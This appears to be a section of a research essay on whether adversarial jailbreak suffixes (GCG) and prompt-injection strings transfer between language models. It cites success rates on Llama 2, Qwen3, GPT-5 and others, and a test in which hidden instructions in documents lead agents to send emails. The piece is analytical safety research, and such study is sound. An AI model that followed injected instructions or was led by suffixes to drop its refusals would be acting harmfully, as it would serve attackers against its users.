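This is a change of behavior, but not in itself an error. Akar measured the language of the answers and whether they fell into repetition, not whether they were correct. A model that names the right capital city in German has still answered correctly. An English-speaking user would not welcome the German, but could have got the same result by asking for it.

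The suffix may even work as an instruction to make the error. Akar also tested versions that another language model had helped rewrite as fluent text, and these did at least as well, scoring 96.7% on Gemma-2-2B and 100% on Llama-3.2-3B. If the garbled strings carry the same message, the models were following a badly spelled instruction. Some of the nonsense prompts in Melamed and colleagues' study seemed to work this way.

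The result still matters for the thin-layer view. Safety training has nothing to do with the choice between English and German, so weakly trained refusals can't be the only reason suffixes work. Suffixes can also move a model between other behaviors it has learned. This fits the view that broad pretraining supplies the behaviors suffixes exploit, since a model that had never learned German couldn't have switched to it. The result doesn't strengthen the comparison with Go, because the ring makes KataGo play worse, while the suffix only makes the model respond in a different language.

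### Beside a lost game

The effects on mathematics are tiny compared with those of the cyclic attack, which beat the original KataGo in most games. Jev's errors are closer to KataGo's losses, because adding a suffix changes 43% of its confident answers, and nearly all of them on some tasks. Inputs with the suffix are therefore a class on which the model fails badly and repeatably. Chance variation explains little of the result, since the team counted a document only if Jev got it wrong in most of ten attempts.

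Jev was less confident in its mistakes than KataGo, which usually stayed confident until just before it lost the ring. The average probability Jev gave to the wrong answer was between 1% and 9% without a suffix, depending on the collection, and between 36% and 55% with one. So the suffixes mostly left Jev uncertain, and a developer who sent uncertain cases to a person would catch many of the errors. With the warning added, though, Jev became more confident in the wrong answer, giving it an average probability of 64% to 79% in the five worst-affected collections.

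One word was enough to reduce the accuracy of the 2019 systems almost to zero, while the suffixes used against Jev had 10 to 27 tokens and failed on more than half of the documents. We would expect this difference if broader training makes blind spots rarer or harder to find. But it may also be because Liu and colleagues had less information about the system they attacked. They saw only Jev's probabilities, while Wallace and colleagues could calculate gradients from the weights of the 2019 systems. The tasks were also different.

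## Whether the suffixes are universal across models

A suffix is universal if it works on many inputs to one model, and transferable if it works on models that researchers did not use in the search. One universal suffix is enough to show that a model has a blind spot, whether the suffix undoes refusals or makes the model misclassify patents. Transfer is better evidence about the cause, because if the same string defeats several models that different companies trained independently, the models probably share whatever makes them vulnerable. They may have learned it from the same web pages, or it may come from a training method that all the companies use.

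If each suffix works only on the model it was found on, the weakness could be an accident of that model's parameters. This wouldn't show that broad training protects models, since each broadly trained model could have its own weakness, but it would remove one reason to think they all learned the same flaw.

The evidence that suffixes work across requests has strengthened since 2023. Zou and colleagues' held-out requests closely resembled those used in the search. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) optimized suffixes on 25 AdvBench requests and tested them on more varied requests, including some for hate speech and for help with tax fraud. On four models that had learned to refuse by imitating sample answers, the suffixes did better on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the original 25, and they carried over nearly as well to three of the four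 other collections of requests. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) similarly found that suffixes optimized for one request on Mistral-7B worked on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time, and that the subjects of the two requests made little difference.

The title of Meade and colleagues' paper refers to generality across models, and there the results are very different.

### Thirteen open models

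Meade and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Six, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, were safety-trained with preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give answers that raters prefer. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, were not.

The team measured how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful answers above the rate for the request alone. For example, Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 8% of the AdvBench requests without a suffix, so a rate of 50% with one would count as a rise of 42 percentage points. This avoids crediting a suffix with harmful answers the model would have given anyway. The team also tested transfer on the same 25 requests used in the search, so a failure to transfer could not be due to unfamiliar requests.

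They first optimized three suffixes on each of the three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, all drawn from Vicuna and Guanaco. Some of these suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat, another open model, and some of those optimized on Vicuna alone worked on Guanaco-7B. The suffixes had almost no effect on the models trained with preference optimization. The average rise was zero for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one of the two Starling models. The suffixes also failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had no preference optimization, so preference optimization isn't the only thing that stops transfer.

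The team also optimized suffixes on the six models trained with preference optimization, singly and in pairs from the same family, in case suffixes from easier models were too weak for the harder ones. None of these nine sets of models produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, although Meta trained both.

The suffixes' failure to transfer within the Llama 2 family is weak evidence about whether the models share flaws, because many of the suffixes barely worked even on the models they were optimized on. The three optimized on the 13B model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of them produced no harmful answers despite up to 24 hours of searching.

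Meade and colleagues claim that most GCG searches don't find a transferable suffix, and that a suffix from a given source doesn't work on most other models. They don't claim that transferable suffixes are impossible, and they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 that Zou and colleagues had reported, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Ball and colleagues also found that transfer depends on the model, the request and the suffix.

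### Models built on the same pretraining

Meade and colleagues also compared models with identical pretraining. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-2-7B on sample answers. Llama-2-7B is the pretrained model from which Meta made Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table compares three of these copies with Meta's chat model. The third column gives the average rate of harmful answers across five collections of requests when no suffix was added.

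| Model | How it learned to refuse | Harmful answers, no suffix | Suffixes optimized on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Meta's safety training, including preference optimization | 0.0% | Slow to find, with low and very uneven success |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Imitating Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers | 0.2% | High success within the first few steps |
| Saferpaca-7B | 2,000 safety examples added to 20,000 ordinary ones | 2.1% | High success within the first few steps |
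| SelfAlign-7B | Examples that a pretrained model wrote from a few human guidelines | 4.8% | High success within the first few steps |

Without a suffix, the four models look about equally safe, and DistilLlama2 is almost indistinguishable from Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model it copied. With a suffix, the three copies are much more vulnerable than the original. Imitating Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers reproduced its refusals but not its resistance to suffixes.

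Saferpaca was also vulnerable to suffixes from other models, while Llama-2-7B-Chat was not. The test used suffixes from 21 sets of source models, three per set. Even the most successful of the other sets had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The breadth of pretraining can't explain these differences, because it was the same for all four models. They are easiest to explain if suffixes defeat a thin layer of refusal training. The result is also compatible with the view that suffixes exploit material learned in broad pretraining, since later training could suppress that material to different degrees. But even on that view, later training accounts for all the variation between the models.

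However, the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of breadth, because the pretraining never varied. If Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted suffixes better than a narrowly trained model, a researcher might credit its broad pretraining. That could be a mistake, because DistilLlama2 had all of that pretraining and was easy to break.

It is also unclear which part of Meta's training made the difference. Preference optimization is the obvious candidate, but the amount of safety training also differed. Meta put its model through several rounds, whereas Saferpaca had only 2,000 safety examples. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to train separate copies of Llama-2-7B with each method on the same requests.

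### The higher rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat

Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded on 84% of held-out requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which seems to conflict with this account of the model as resistant. Meade and colleagues repeated that experiment with three suffixes per model and the older grading method, which only checks for stock refusal phrases.

| Model and requests | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues, best of three | Meade and colleagues, average |
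|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, requests used in the search | 100% | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Vicuna-7B, new requests | 98% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, requests used in the search | 88% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, new requests | 84% | 59.7% | 38.0% |

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best of the three suffixes came close to the 2023 result on the requests used in the search, but their average was much lower. The standard deviation was 30 points on those requests and about 20 on the new ones. Luck in the search therefore probably explains much of the disagreement between published rates, and the best suffix from several searches is a poor guide to what a typical search finds. But an attacker needs only one good suffix, so the best result may matter more than the average for judging the danger.

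Llama-2-7B-Chat is therefore harder to attack than models with the same pretraining but weaker safety training, though it isn't immune. This fits the graded view that training changes how much effort an attack takes.

### Suffixes from a small Qwen model

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested whether strings transfer between newer models in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026). They used GCG to optimize strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

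This was a test of prompt injection, in which an agent (a model that can use tools such as email or banking software) reads a document containing a hidden instruction to do something its user never asked for. The optimized tokens went before and after this instruction, so they weren't strictly suffixes. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. This is harder to achieve than getting a model to give a harmful answer.

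The team chose 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal for which a string had already worked on Qwen3-4B. Some strings came from a search on a single combination, and others from a search on many at once.

| Model | Strings found on one combination | Strings found on many |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in the search | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
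| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The suffixes succeeded in roughly 25% to 36% of attempts on the ordinary Qwen models, and somewhat less often on the version that reasons at length before acting. The largest Qwen model has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source model, so size alone doesn't prevent transfer. Outside the Qwen family, the suffixes almost never worked, though Gemini was a partial exception. Hofer and colleagues also cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that worked on Qwen failed on every closed commercial model.

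The transfer rates within the family probably overstate what the optimized tokens contributed, because agents sometimes follow a hidden instruction without them. Qwen3-4B did so in about a quarter of cases in one of the four kinds of software tested, about a fifth in another, and almost never in the other two. The transfer rates include these successes, which Meade and colleagues' measure subtracts. This isn't a problem for the low rates on GPT-5 and Claude, which are close to zero even with such successes included.

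Strings from one small model may also be an unusually weak test, since Zou and colleagues' most transferable suffixes came from several models. The results don't cover the newest systems, since GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came out in 2025. FAR.AI's 2026 test of newer models used known jailbreaks, not newly optimized suffixes.

### Low transfer and a model's own suffixes

A model with a low transfer rate may still be vulnerable to suffixes optimized on it directly. Suffixes optimized on other models had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but in the repeated experiment, suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself worked on 38% of new requests on average, at least when graded leniently.

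Nobody outside OpenAI can run GCG on GPT-5, but Hofer and colleagues also attacked it with readable instructions that another language model wrote and revised after seeing the results. About 5% of these attempts succeeded, compared with under 1% for the strings from open models. With four independent attempts at each combination of task and goal, at least one succeeded on 30% of the combinations. The transfer test therefore missed some of GPT-5's weaknesses, though these were to readable instructions rather than nonsense strings.

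A model may also resist suffixes optimized on it. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B as a defense against transfer. Afterward, suffixes from 19 other models and suffixes optimized on the retrained model each succeeded about 1% of the time. A method that rephrases requests in readable language still succeeded 42% of the time. The retrained model's transfer rate was about as low as GPT-5's, and only direct attacks could show what the retrained model was vulnerable to.

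Low transfer also doesn't show that two models have different flaws. Suppose a string can work on a second model only if that model has the same flaw and the string manages to trigger it. The transfer rate is then

*T* = *sd*

where *s* is the probability that the second model shares the flaw and *d* is the probability that the string triggers it if so. A transfer rate of 4% could mean that the flaw is rarely shared (*s* = 0.04, *d* = 1), or that every model has it but strings fitted to one model seldom trigger it in another (*s* = 1, *d* = 0.04).

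Go programs seem to share the flaw even though the attack seldom transfers. The attacker won only 4% to 6% of its games against other superhuman programs, apparently because it had memorized how KataGo plays. But the experienced player who gave that explanation also said that all the neural Go programs of 2023 badly misjudge the same final positions. They choose differently among moves they rate almost equally, so during the long encirclement another program may happen to play a move that spoils the plan without detecting the threat.

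Tseng and colleagues' transformer fits this account too. It rarely lost to the original attacker but usually lost once the attacker had trained against it. If researchers had tested only the original attacker, they might have concluded that using a different kind of network solves the problem.

Language models could share a flaw even if each needs a different string to trigger it. In all four models that Ball and colleagues studied, suffixes tended to succeed when they pushed the activations against the refusal direction, but the strings that did this differed between models. A small change to a model can also prevent most transfer. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes hardly transferred in either direction between open models and versions of them with a small set of added parameters. The method's developers designed those parameters as a defense, so an ordinary update might have less effect.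 Still, each pair of models had the same pretraining, so low transfer is weak evidence that two models learned different things from their data.

### Explanations of transfer

Some suffixes do transfer between models, and researchers have proposed several reasons. One of the best-known comes from work on image classifiers. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that help predict the label but that people can't see or don't use. They called these non-robust features. A classifier trained only for accuracy learns to use them, and an attacker can change them without a person noticing. Separate classifiers trained on similar photographs learn many of the same features, so an attack on one often works on another.

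To test this, they altered photographs until a classifier mislabeled them, for example by labeling a dog as a cat. They then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with the wrong labels. Those labels would have looked like mistakes to a person, but the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained real information that a classifier can use to recognize cats.

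The trigger word "nobody" is a close parallel in text. It exploited a real pattern in Wallace and colleagues' dataset and transferred to another system trained on the same sentences. If jailbreak suffixes also work this way, more data of the same kind won't help, because the models are correctly learning patterns in the data.

But this explanation predicts more transfer than the recent tests found. The big developers all train on large amounts of web text, and much of it probably overlaps. If every model had learned the same fragile cues for dropping a refusal from that text, suffixes from Qwen3-4B should have worked on GPT-5 more often than they did. Melamed and colleagues' garbled versions of ordinary instructions did work on unrelated models. So models may share cues about what a text means, while the cues that undo refusals may depend more on each developer's safety training. The comparison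 is imperfect, because the garbled prompts started from readable ones and developers may have trained their newer models to resist suffixes.

Zou and colleagues attributed the high rates on GPT-3.5 to Vicuna having learned partly from ChatGPT's answers. If so, the two models were not independent, and we can learn little about broad training in general from a suffix that works on both.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested imitation directly by training one open model to copy another's answers to harmless requests, using three pairs of models from different families. In every pair, this training made jailbreaks, including suffixes optimized with GCG, transfer better from the imitator to the model it copied. Since the imitators were trained only on answers to harmless requests, they must have learned something more general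 than the copied models' refusals.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then divided the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. In one pair, imitation raised this score from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to an increase from about 44 shared prompts to about 59.

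Across 20 open models, the team also found that when two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Most of the jailbreaks compared were readable, and the imitation experiment changed the models through fine-tuning, so it can't show that the flaw comes from pretraining.

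Meade and colleagues' results also show that training a source model to imitate the target isn't enough to make suffixes transfer. DistilLlama2 had the same pretraining as Llama-2-7B-Chat and had learned from its answers, which should make it an ideal source. It was one of the 21 sources the team tried, and none of the others had much effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes seem to transfer only when the source resembles the target and the target is weak enough.

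Wertheizer and colleagues more directly compared the similarity of models' representations with suffix transfer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91 among models from the same family. Between families it was −0.34, so pairs with more similar representations had slightly less transfer, and three other measures of similarity also gave negative correlations. These negative correlations are hard to reconcile with Wertheizer and colleagues' view that shared representations cause transfer. Models in a family also tend to share a vocabulary, training data and safety training, any of which could produce the high correlation. Between families, differences in how well the target models resist attack may matter more than similarity.

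Shared training data could still explain some of the similarity. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that models had more similar representations when their training datasets overlapped and when they had learned similar tasks, and that the effect was strongest when both were true. To test whether overlapping data also produces shared blind spots, researchers could pretrain pairs of models on text collections that overlap to different degrees and give every model the same safety training. They would need to measure how well suffixes transfer between models and also search for suffixes on each model directly, because a model that resists a transferred suffix may still be vulnerable to a different one.
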